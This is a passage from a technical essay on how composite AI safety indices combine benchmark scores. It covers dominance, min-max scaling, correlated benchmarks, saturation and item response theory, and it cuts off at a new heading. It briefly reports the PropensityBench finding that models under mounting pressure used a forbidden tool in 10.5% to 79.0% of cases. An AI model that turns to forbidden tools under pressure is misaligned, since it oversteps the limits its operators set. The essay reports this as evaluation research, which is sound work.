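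Pal, whose jailbreak results appeared in an earlier section, combines min-max scaling with a geometric mean. The composite has four sub-scores, each scaled from 0 to 100 across twelve models:

- how often harmful requests succeed inside jailbreak templates;
- how often a reply is neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance;
- the *uplift*, which is the attack success rate with templates minus the rate for plain requests;
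- the gap between success rates for cybercrime requests and for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Lower is better on all four measures, so the scaling reverses them. Gemini-2.5-Pro is best on every sub-score and gets 100. Qwen2.5-0.5B is worst on at least one sub-score, which scales to 0 and makes its geometric mean 0.

That zero depends on the other models in the table. Llama-3.2-1B scores about 20, but if Pal had left out Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B would have come last on the first three sub-scores and received 0 for the same replies. Pal offers the composite only as a description of each model's profile and warns against treating it as a calibrated measure.

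### When more is not better

A model can also improve its uplift sub-score in two ways, by resisting jailbreaks better or by complying with plain harmful requests more often. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 3.4% of plain requests and 17.4% of those in jailbreak templates, for an uplift of 14 points and a composite of about 84. If its compliance with plain requests rose to 9.4% and nothing else changed, its uplift would fall to 8 points and its composite would rise to about 87. If one model dominates another on the four sub-scores, the composite never ranks the dominant model lower, but it can when the dominance is on the failure rates used to calculate those sub-scores.

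Refusal rates cause the same difficulty more often. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones and reports one overall refusal rate. A model that refuses 95 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones gets 50%, as does a model that refuses 50 of each. Neither "higher is better" nor "lower is better" would separate them. If compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones are separate components, the first model has a failure rate of 5% on both and the second has 50% on both, so the first dominates.

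The separation matters for real models too. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark that strongly affected the table of 13 models, on a set of models released in 2024 and 2025. Every model refused at least 83% of the harmful requests. Refusal of the harmless ones ranged from 0% to 60%, with Claude 3 Haiku refusing the most. A score based only on the harmful requests would have missed most of the differences between these models.

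For capability benchmarks, whether a higher score counts as safer depends on who will use the model. Shanghai AI Lab includes tests of cybersecurity knowledge in its capability score for cyber risk, and that knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. An evaluator must decide which use matters more before choosing a direction for this score in a safety index.

Even when the direction is clear, how the evaluator reverses a column can affect the ranking. Suppose model X fails on 1% of one test and 40% of another, and Y fails on 10% and 20%. The arithmetic mean puts Y ahead whether it averages the failure rates (15 against 20.5) or the pass rates (85 against 79.5). The geometric mean puts X ahead on failure rates (6.3 against 14.1) but Y ahead on pass rates (84.9 against 77.1). The ranking changes because subtracting from 100 moves the zero, and the geometric mean reliably preserves rankings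 only when the zero stays fixed.

Geometric means of failure rates and of pass rates both preserve dominance, but they treat uneven results differently. With failure rates, one excellent result can make up for a very bad one, because a failure rate near zero pulls the whole score towards zero. A geometric mean of pass rates penalises the bad result more heavily. An evaluator who chooses the geometric mean to catch weak spots should therefore use pass rates.

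### Faults that an index inherits

A component can also mislead because of the way its benchmark marks the answers. Wang and colleagues checked this for four benchmarks of AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each record is safe. It reports F1, a common measure of how well a classifier finds the cases it is looking for:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

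where TP is the number of unsafe records that the model flags, FP the number of safe records that it flags by mistake, and FN the number of unsafe records that it misses. The current version has 301 unsafe records and 270 safe ones. A program that always answers "unsafe" has TP = 301, FP = 270 and FN = 0, so its F1 is 602/872, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, flagged about 39% of the unsafe records and passed 79% of the safe ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.49.

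The F1 of a program that always answers "unsafe" also depends on the share of records that are unsafe. If that share is π, the F1 is 2π/(1 + π), which is about 0.95 when 90% of the records are unsafe.

Yet F1 passes the dominance test. If we treat the share of unsafe records flagged and the share of safe records passed as two components, F1 rises with both, provided the model flags at least one unsafe record. The program that always answers "unsafe" is hard to dominate, because a model must also flag every unsafe record and pass at least one safe one. F1 gives so little credit for passing safe records that the program can still score well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two components, also preserves dominance and gives the program a score of 0.5.

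The measure a benchmark uses can also determine whether one model dominates another. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on R-Judge and on two benchmarks from the table of 13 models, InjecAgent (prompt injection) and AgentHarm (harmful tasks). The table below shows how much the results differ for four of the 18 models. Higher is safer in every column, and the first column is the share of safe records passed.

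| Model | R-Judge, safe records passed | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

GPT-4.1-nano dominates GPT-4o-mini if the evaluator scores R-Judge by the share of safe records passed, but neither model dominates the other if the evaluator uses balanced accuracy.

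The three benchmarks also rank different models first. Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B is the safest on AgentHarm, but it passes the fewest safe records on R-Judge and has the second-lowest score on InjecAgent. GPT-4.1-nano ranks first on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues don't see this disagreement as a flaw, since the benchmarks test different behaviours, but it means that none of the three can replace the others as a general safety score.

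Llama-3.1-8B may score well partly because it is less capable. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. A similar question arises on InjecAgent, where only 116 of the model's 300 responses were valid. If the evaluator counts invalid responses as safe, Llama-3.1-8B scores 73.7% and Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 71.3%. If the evaluator counts them as successful attacks, Llama scores 12.3% and Gemini scores 70.3%. An index that receives only the final percentage cannot distinguish a model that declined to do harm from one that was unable to, and changing the index's weights or formula does not fix this.

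## What do correlated benchmarks do to a safety index?

In an equal-weight average, a behaviour counts for more if more benchmarks measure it. Suppose an evaluator adds a second jailbreak test to the invented table of three models, and every model gets the same score as on the first. Jailbreak resistance now has half the total weight instead of a third. C's average rises from 77 to 81.75, while A's falls from 80 to 77.5 and B's from 76 to 74.5. C moves from second place to first, although the evaluator has learned nothing new about the models.

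Even with this double counting, a model that dominates another still gets a higher composite score, because the weights are still positive. A near-copy of a benchmark shifts the weights in the same way, but a small reversal in its scores can also end one model's dominance over another.

Two of the four sub-scores in Pal's jailbreak composite are closely related. One is the attack success rate with jailbreak templates, and the other is the uplift in that rate over plain requests. They are close whenever a model seldom complies with plain requests, so half of the composite then depends largely on one measurement.

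### Stated weights and actual influence

Even without copies, equal weights seldom give benchmarks equal influence on the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a component's influence by how much less the index would vary, on average, if that component were the same for everyone. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the component and the index. For a weighted sum,

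variance of the index = the sum of wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ over all i and j,

where σᵢⱼ is the covariance of components i and j, and σᵢᵢ is the variance of component i. The covariance of component i with the index is the sum of wⱼσᵢⱼ over all j, so

influence of i = (sum of wⱼσᵢⱼ over all j)² / (σᵢᵢ × variance of the index).

Suppose an index gives a weight of 1/3 each to a truthfulness test and two refusal tests, all with a variance of 1. The refusal tests have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with truthfulness. The variance of the index is (3 + 2 × 0.7)/9 = 4.4/9. Truthfulness has a covariance of 1/3 with the index, which gives it an influence of 1/4.4, or 0.227. Each refusal test has a covariance of 1.7/3 and an influence of 1.7²/4.4, or 0.657. The three influences add up to more than 1 because the refusal tests share some of theirs. Paruolo and colleagues use the same numbers for a university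 dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching has almost three times the influence of publications.

Differences in spread have a similar effect. In another of their examples, three uncorrelated components again have equal weights, but one has a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. The first has an influence of 0.778 and the others 0.016 each. Min-max scaling doesn't prevent this, because it gives components the same range but not the same variance. In the 2008 Times Higher Education ranking of universities, recruiters' opinions had a weight of 10% and an influence of 0.45, while the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% and an influence of 0.19.

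An older measure, the *effective weight*, is easier to compare with the stated weight. It is the covariance of wᵢxᵢ with the index, divided by the variance of the index, and the effective weights always sum to 1. Paruolo and colleagues prefer their own measure because effective weights can be negative and so are not true shares of the variance. But for a safety index, a negative value is useful to know. The next table gives the effective weights for the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested, using the equal-weight average of all nine benchmarks from the earlier section.

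| Benchmark | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn (prompt injection) | 11% | 31% |
| Skill-Inject (prompt injection) | 11% | 23% |
| PrivacyLens (leaks) | 11% | 16% |
| NAAMSE (jailbreaks) | 11% | 10% |
| HarmBench (harmful instructions) | 11% | 8% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks) | 11% | 8% |
| SafeToolBench (use of tools) | 11% | 5% |
| InjecAgent (prompt injection) | 11% | 4% |
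| XSTest (over-refusal) | 11% | −5% |

The three prompt-injection tests have a third of the stated weight but 58% of the effective weight. Nearly all of that comes from AgentDyn and Skill-Inject, where the models' scores differ most. InjecAgent adds little because its scores span only 14 points, compared with 87 on AgentDyn.

XSTest's negative effective weight means that models with higher averages tend to have lower XSTest scores. But its stated weight is still positive, so a gain of 9 points on XSTest raises a model's average by 1 point, and the index preserves dominance.

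### Eight benchmarks and at least two traits

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examines these correlations on a much larger scale, using responses from up to 192 chat models to eight benchmarks. The researchers collected one response per model to each prompt and scored it by the benchmark's own method, so a higher score was always better by that benchmark's standard. For each benchmark, they used an item response model to estimate each chat model's ability and each prompt's difficulty. They then compared the abilities of the 134 chat models with no missing scores.

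If all eight benchmarks measured one thing called safety, a single unobserved trait would explain most of the differences between models. The researchers checked this with factor analysis, which looks for a few such traits, or factors, that could account for the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | What each tests |
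|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling requests whose harm depends on context |

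HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so they rank the models in much the same way. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), because models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm (0.65).

The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. The one-factor model fits badly by every measure the researchers used, but some measures support two factors and others three, so the researchers treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion. The third factor could partly reflect how responses are marked, not just what its name suggests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which share this factor, are the only two of the eight benchmarks that mark responses by searching for set phrases.

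An equal-weight average of the eight benchmarks would give 62.5% of the weight to the five tests of refusing harmful requests and 12.5% to OR-Bench-Hard. A model that gained 4 points on each of the five by refusing more of everything could lose almost 20 points on OR-Bench-Hard and still raise its average. The average would preserve dominance, since neither version of the model dominates the other. But it would reward a change that many users would regret, and the researchers warn that an unweighted average hides this trade-off.

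### How weights become negative

Some evaluators derive the weights from the data instead of choosing them. Principal component analysis, a common method, standardises the scores and finds the weighted sum that varies most among the models, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. A single-factor model provides weights through its *loadings*, which show how strongly each benchmark is associated with the factor and in which direction. If every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, the first principal component gives them all positive weights and so preserves dominance. But an over-refusal test that correlates negatively with the rest can get a negative weight.

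To see what this does, take toy loadings of 0.6 for each of two tests of refusing harmful requests and −0.5 for a test of answering harmless ones. These are made-up numbers, applied here directly to percentages:

| Model | Harmful refused, test 1 | Harmful refused, test 2 | Harmless answered | Toy factor score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 90 | 90 | 50 | 83 | 76.7 |
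| Same model, over-refusal reduced | 90 | 90 | 90 | 63 | 90.0 |
| Model that refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 66.7 |

The second model dominates the first but scores 20 points lower because its developer stopped it from refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses everything gets the highest possible score, even though it is useless. Reversing all the signs wouldn't help, because a model would then lose points for refusing harmful requests.

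Real loadings follow the same pattern. The researchers fitted a one-dimensional model to the individual prompts and found average loadings of +0.92 for HarmBench, +0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. They rejected this model and did not propose it as a safety score, but an evaluator who wanted a single number could easily use it as one.

The study also shows why a negative weight can look like an improvement. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the average correlation between it, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench from −0.18 to 0.78. It also made the composite of the three easier to recover from a few prompts. A selection of 25 prompts reproduced the composite's ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. The reversed composite is a coherent measure of how strict a model is, but as a safety index it rewards refusing harmless requests. An evaluator who chose the more statistically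 consistent version would pick the one that violates dominance.

Attempts to correct for correlation can produce negative weights too. Paruolo and colleagues show that, in the linear case, exactly one set of weights gives the components any chosen ratio of influences. For the example with one truthfulness test and two refusal tests, weights of 46%, 27% and 27% make all three equally influential. But no mixture of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench with positive weights can make HarmBench twice as influential, because the two rank models so similarly that SORRY-Bench would have an influence of 0.89², or 0.79, even if the index used only HarmBench. On standardised scores, that ratio would take weights of about 1.97 for HarmBench and −0.97 for SORRY-Bench.

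*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) found the same problem in the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. The index's publishers gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components, including safeguards, 0.2 each. For the components' actual influence to match those proportions, reporting would need a weight of 1.30 and safeguards a weight of −0.46, so a country that improved its safeguards would lose points. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting. They advise index developers to use such results to learn how an index behaves rather than apply the weights blindly.

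They also regard negative correlations between components as a sign of a conceptual problem, and cite an earlier review of the Sustainable Society Index that recommended presenting such components separately. In AI safety, the negative correlation reflects a real trade-off, and both sides matter. The correlation describes only the models tested so far. If developers learned to reduce over-refusal without weakening other safeguards, it would shrink, and any weights derived from it would change.

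### When safety scores follow capability

Benchmarks may also correlate because they all partly measure general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models of the time, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. They gave each model a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 capability benchmarks, and calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

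| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

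For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the first three safety benchmarks were hard to distinguish from tests of capability. Ren and colleagues argued that a developer could train a larger model, score higher on such tests and present the result as progress on safety, a practice they called *safetywashing*. More capable models did worse on sycophancy.

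A benchmark's correlation with accuracy can depend on the measure as well as the topic. Ren and colleagues used two measures of how well models' confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, so it mostly follows accuracy across different models.

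Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) later found, in *PropensityBench*, only a weak correlation, about 0.10, between models' safety on a test of behaviour and their ratings on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. They gave 12 models tasks with two tools, a permitted one that always returned an error and a forbidden one that worked. They then sent each model up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, such as tighter deadlines, and recorded whether it used the forbidden tool. The rate of forbidden tool use ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

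With 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.64. This rules out a correlation as strong as TruthfulQA's, but not a moderate one. The scores also depended on the test's design. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's rate of using it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the instructions still warned against it.

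An index built from ETHICS, TruthfulQA and the Brier score would therefore count capability about three times. It would preserve dominance, but a rise in the index would be weak evidence that developers had made models safer in any way that scaling alone would not. One remedy is to subtract from each model's score the usual score of equally capable models. Suppose model G scores 75 on a truthfulness test and models as capable as G usually score 78, while model H scores 70 and models as capable as H usually score 68. The adjusted scores are −3 for G and +2 for H. If the two models tie on every other safety test, G dominates H on the published scores but ranks below H after the adjustment.

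The adjustment suits a research funder who wants to know which developer's safety work is having an effect. It would mislead a hospital choosing between the two models, because G's answers are more truthful, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. An evaluator can publish the correlation beside the unadjusted index without changing any model's rank.

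### Sharing weight among similar benchmarks

Double counting has a simpler remedy than negative weights, which is to make similar benchmarks share their weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* does this using written descriptions of the benchmarks. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the similarity of two benchmarks falls from 1 towards 0 as the angle between their vectors grows. Before rescaling, the weight of benchmark i is

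uᵢ = 1 / (the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself).

A benchmark unlike any other gets a weight of 1. Five identical copies get 1/5 each, so together they count as one benchmark. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 get 1/1.5 each, or 1.33 in total. Each weight is 1 divided by a sum of similarities that is finite and at least 1. Every weight is therefore positive, and a weighted average that used these weights would preserve dominance.

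Unlike an average, the full method doesn't guarantee that a model scores at least as high as any model it dominates. It fits a curve to each benchmark that relates scores to general ability, then finds the ability that best matches each model's scores. With complete results, fixed curves and fixed weights, a dominating model would never get a lower ability estimate. However, the method reduces the influence of outliers. If a score is r standard deviations from the value the curve predicts, and r is more than 3, its weight is multiplied by (3/r)². A score 3 standard deviations above the prediction keeps its full weight and pulls the estimate up in proportion to 3, while a score 6 standard deviations above keeps a quarter of its weight and pulls the estimate up in proportion to 1.5. A model that improves on a benchmark where it already does surprisingly well could therefore end up with a lower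 ability estimate.

The researchers tested the method on 354 models and 148 general benchmarks, for which developers had reported about a tenth of the possible scores. They added four copies of one benchmark, measured how far models moved in the ranking, and repeated this for seven others. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places when all benchmarks had equal weights and 0.63 places when similar benchmarks shared their weight.

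Missing scores weakened this protection. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, sharing weights slightly increased the average movement, from 0.68 places to 0.76. A model with a score only on the original got a fifth of the weight meant for the group. The researchers fixed this by calculating each model's weights from the benchmarks it had scores on, which reduced the average movement to 0.15 places.

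Sharing weights made the rankings more stable but no better at predicting the models' order on benchmarks left out of the calculation. The researchers have not tested the method on a safety index, where the benchmarks' descriptions may be a poor guide to what they have in common. For example, HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench all test refusal of harmful requests, but each belongs to a different factor in the eight-benchmark study.

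An evaluator could use those factors to group the benchmarks without using the loadings as weights. For example, an index could give a quarter of the weight to each of four groups: the three strictness tests, OR-Bench-Hard on its own, the two truthfulness tests and the two contextual-harm tests. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB would then have a twelfth each, OR-Bench-Hard a quarter and the other four tests an eighth each. Over-refusal would count twice as much as in the plain average. The index would preserve dominance because all the weights are positive.

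Whether two correlated benchmarks should each get full weight is a value judgement. A high correlation doesn't prove that they measure the same thing. Models that resist prompt injection may also leak less private data because careful developers work on both problems, and an evaluator could reasonably give both benchmarks full weight. Even when two tests measure the same behaviour, it is usually better to split the weight between them than to drop one. *Balance of Benchmarks* ran simulations that kept the total weight of each ability fixed. Adding new measurements of an ability reduced the error in the estimates, but adding exact copies of existing ones did not.

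## What happens when benchmarks saturate, and do latent-ability scores help?

A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading models all score close to the maximum. Its scores then hardly separate them, even though the models may still differ in ways that matter.

### What a ceiling hides

Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to one request in 5,000 and model B to one in 1,000, and both take a test with 500 prompts. A gets a perfect score with probability 0.9998^500, or 0.90, and B with probability 0.999^500, or 0.61. Both get perfect scores about 55% of the time. Over a million real requests, B would give about 1,000 harmful answers and A about 200. If the two models are equally good at everything else, A dominates B, but no index can rank A above B when their scores are identical.

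A ceiling can also create false dominance. If B were better than A at resisting prompt injection but both models scored 100% on that test, A would appear to dominate B when it led on any other benchmark and trailed on none.

Min-max scaling makes saturation worse because it stretches the remaining differences to fill the range from 0 to 1. In the next invented example, each test has 500 prompts.

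| Model | Refuses harmful requests (%) | Resists jailbreaks (%) | Raw average | Scaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98.4 | 80 | 89.2 | 0.90 |
| Q | 98.0 | 85 | 91.5 | 0.75 |
| R | 97.6 | 60 | 78.8 | 0.00 |

P refused two more harmful requests than Q, and Q resisted 25 more jailbreaks than P. Q has the higher raw average, but P comes first after scaling because its lead of two spans half the refusal scale, while Q's lead of 25 spans a fifth of the jailbreak scale. If P and Q swapped refusal scores on a second run, the scaled averages would become 0.65 for P and 1.00 for Q.

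### How sampling error hides dominance

A swap like that would be unremarkable. If each prompt is an independent draw from a large pool of similar prompts, a score s on n prompts has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s)/n).

A score of 98% on 500 prompts has a standard error of √(0.98 × 0.02/500) = 0.0063, or 0.63 percentage points. The gap between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.89 points. The three refusal scores in the table lie within 0.8 points of one another, so the standard error of a single gap is larger than the entire range used for min-max scaling.

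The standard error of the gap is smaller if both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones. Two models that score 98% on the same 500 prompts each fail 10. If eight of those failures are shared, the models differ on only four prompts, and the standard error of the gap falls to √4/500, or 0.4 points. Tests of ordinary size still cannot detect small differences near the ceiling. With separately drawn prompts, each model would need about 5,300 for a gap between 98% and 98.5% to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance.

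Sampling error is more likely to hide dominance when there are more benchmarks. Suppose A is truly better than B by one standard error of the difference on each of k benchmarks. If the errors are roughly normal, A scores higher on any one benchmark with probability 0.84. If they are also independent, A scores higher on all k with probability 0.84^k. The last column of the table shows how often the equal-weight average ranks A first, assuming the same standard error on every benchmark.

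| Benchmarks | A appears to dominate, true lead of 1 standard error | A appears to dominate, true lead of 2 standard errors | Average ranks A first, true lead of 1 standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 | 42% | 89% | 99% |
| 9 | 21% | 81% | 99.9% |

As benchmarks are added, the average becomes more reliable and observed dominance becomes rarer. With nine benchmarks, the better model almost always has the higher average, but when one model truly dominates another, the measured scores show it about one time in five.

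The opposite mistake, seeing dominance where there is none, is much less common. If two models are equally good on nine benchmarks, one will beat the other on all nine by luck only 0.4% of the time. Observed dominance across many unsaturated benchmarks is therefore good evidence of a real difference, but a lack of observed dominance is weak evidence of a real trade-off.

### Which benchmarks are saturated?

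Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. If the top models are merely indistinguishable, they call it stagnated, since better models may pull apart again. They measure saturation by

S = e^(−R²),

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. S is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. They found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, which they label high or very high. The 60 cover mainly knowledge, reasoning, coding and other capabilities.

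That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replace the number of items, n, with its square root. For a 500-item test on which the first model scores 98% and the fifth 97%, this gives a standard error of 4.7 points and an S of 0.96 (very high). The ordinary formula gives 1.0 points and an S of 0.36 (moderate). When they tried the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% kept the same label. Since the ordinary formula always gives a smaller error, fewer than 29 benchmarks would probably count as highly saturated under it.

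For safety, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, report how many models score above 95%:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models tested | Models above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | Resisting hostile dialogues written by people | 77 | 67 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 77 | 19 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Refusing requests in 314 categories of risk | 82 | 0 |
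| SafetyBench | Answering multiple-choice questions on safety | 29 | 0 |
| WMDP-Bio | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | 29 | 0 |

The Anthropic Red Team benchmark is clearly saturated, and Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for it, *Anthropic Red Team*, lists it as such. The benchmark is part of HELM Safety, where the leading models are nearly tied. HarmBench still separates most models but not the best ones. Of the 13 models Hu and colleagues tested on it, the three safest score within 0.6 points of one another.

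Not every zero in the last column means there is room to improve. WMDP-Bio counts a wrong answer as safe, so a model that guessed at random among the four options would score about 75%. To score above 95%, a model would have to refuse or deliberately avoid the right answers.

Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a valid test saturates, models may have mastered the task, and a world in which every model refused every harmful request would be safer than today's. But a perfect score doesn't prove that a model never fails. A model with no failures on 500 prompts could still fail up to 0.6% of the time, at 95% confidence, and attackers also use prompts that aren't in published tests.

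### The logistic model

Latent-ability scores come from educational testing, where the method is known as item response theory. Its standard form, the *two-parameter logistic model*, gives the probability that a model responds safely to item j as

Pⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))),

where θ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ is its slope, also called its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty responds safely half the time. The slope determines how quickly that changes. If θ is one unit above bⱼ, the probability is 88% for a slope of 2 and 62% for a slope of 0.5.

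Suppose the slopes and difficulties are already known, and let xⱼ be 1 if the model responded safely to item j and 0 if it didn't. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, which makes the observed responses as probable as possible, is the value that solves

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + … + aₙPₙ.

Only the left side depends on the responses, and the right side always increases with θ. The estimate therefore ranks models that answer the same items by the weighted sum of their safe responses, with the slopes as weights. If every slope is positive, changing an unsafe response to a safe one raises the left side, and so raises θ. A model that responds safely to everything gets an infinite estimate, but evaluators can avoid this by assuming in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution. A standard normal distribution adds θ to the right side, which still increases with θ, so the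 same argument holds.

Prompt difficulties don't appear on the left side of the equation, so a safe response to a hard prompt counts no more than one to an easy prompt with the same slope. Difficulty earns extra credit only when the AI models being compared answer different prompts.

This result concerns dominance across individual items, which is rarer than dominance across benchmark scores. Suppose a benchmark has three prompts with slopes of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Model A responds safely to the last two and scores 67%, while model B responds safely only to the first and scores 33%. Weighting each safe response by its slope gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 2, so B gets the higher ability estimate. An evaluator who treats the benchmark score as the component will see a violation of dominance. Equal slopes would prevent this, but *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that slopes varied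 about tenfold within each of its eight benchmarks and that statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight. In practice the two rankings are close. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between ability and the plain score on all six of their benchmarks.

### Does the logistic scale undo saturation?

Spagliardi and colleagues present the method as a way to separate models at the ceiling. The 67 models above 95% on Anthropic Red Team have abilities from 1.19 to 6.06, and a model that scores 0.957 can have an ability almost five units below one that scores 0.999. But on 1,000 prompts, those scores mean 43 failures and one failure. The difference between the raw scores is more than six standard errors, so it is enough to separate the two models without a latent scale.

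A latent-ability scale widens the gaps between scores near the ceiling, but it also widens their standard errors. If all 500 items have a slope of 1 and the same difficulty, a score of 98% puts a model 3.89 units above that difficulty and a score of 99% puts it 4.60 above. The gap of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.55, so it amounts to 1.3 standard errors. On the percentage scale, the gap is 1 point with a standard error of 0.77, which is also 1.3 standard errors. The logistic scale makes it easier to see that 99% means half as many failures as 98%, but it adds no evidence that the two models differ.

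Item slopes can add a little information, because failing a prompt that sharply separates safe models from unsafe ones is more informative than failing a noisy one. Linking several benchmarks helps more. If a hard test and an easy one measure the same ability, the hard test can separate models that tie on the easy one, and both sets of results fit on one scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. At launch, Epoch AI described the ECI as "saturation-proof". According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now draws on 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

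Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the logistic formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

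Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using Bayesian methods. It starts with a range of plausible values for each, then gives more weight to those that fit the scores. Observed scores vary around μ according to a beta distribution, which covers values strictly between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI first raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any score above 0.999 to 0.999. The reported ECI is the average of the plausible values for C, with a 90% interval. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

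The documentation describes no step that fills in missing scores. The fit uses only existing scores, so a benchmark with no score for a model has no direct effect on that model's estimate. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9, and the fit then uses all its scores, including those outside that range.

Whether the index preserves dominance depends on how a higher score affects the estimate. If a model's score on one benchmark rises from y to y′ and the benchmark's parameters stay fixed, the logarithm of the likelihood changes by

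μφ × [ln(y′/(1 − y′)) − ln(y/(1 − y))],

plus a term that is the same for every capability. Here φ is a positive number that depends on how noisy the benchmark is. The bracket is positive because y′ is higher than y. Epoch AI allows only positive slopes, so μ is larger for higher capabilities, and the change therefore favours every higher capability over every lower one. The estimate must rise, unless both scores lie beyond the same limit, in which case it stays the same.

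If A dominates B and both took the same benchmarks, A's estimate is at least as high as B's for any fixed set of difficulties and slopes. This remains true when the evaluator averages over many plausible sets, as Epoch AI does, because each set applies to both models. But adding a third model can change the difficulties and slopes, which can reverse the order of two models when neither dominates the other.

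### When models take different tests

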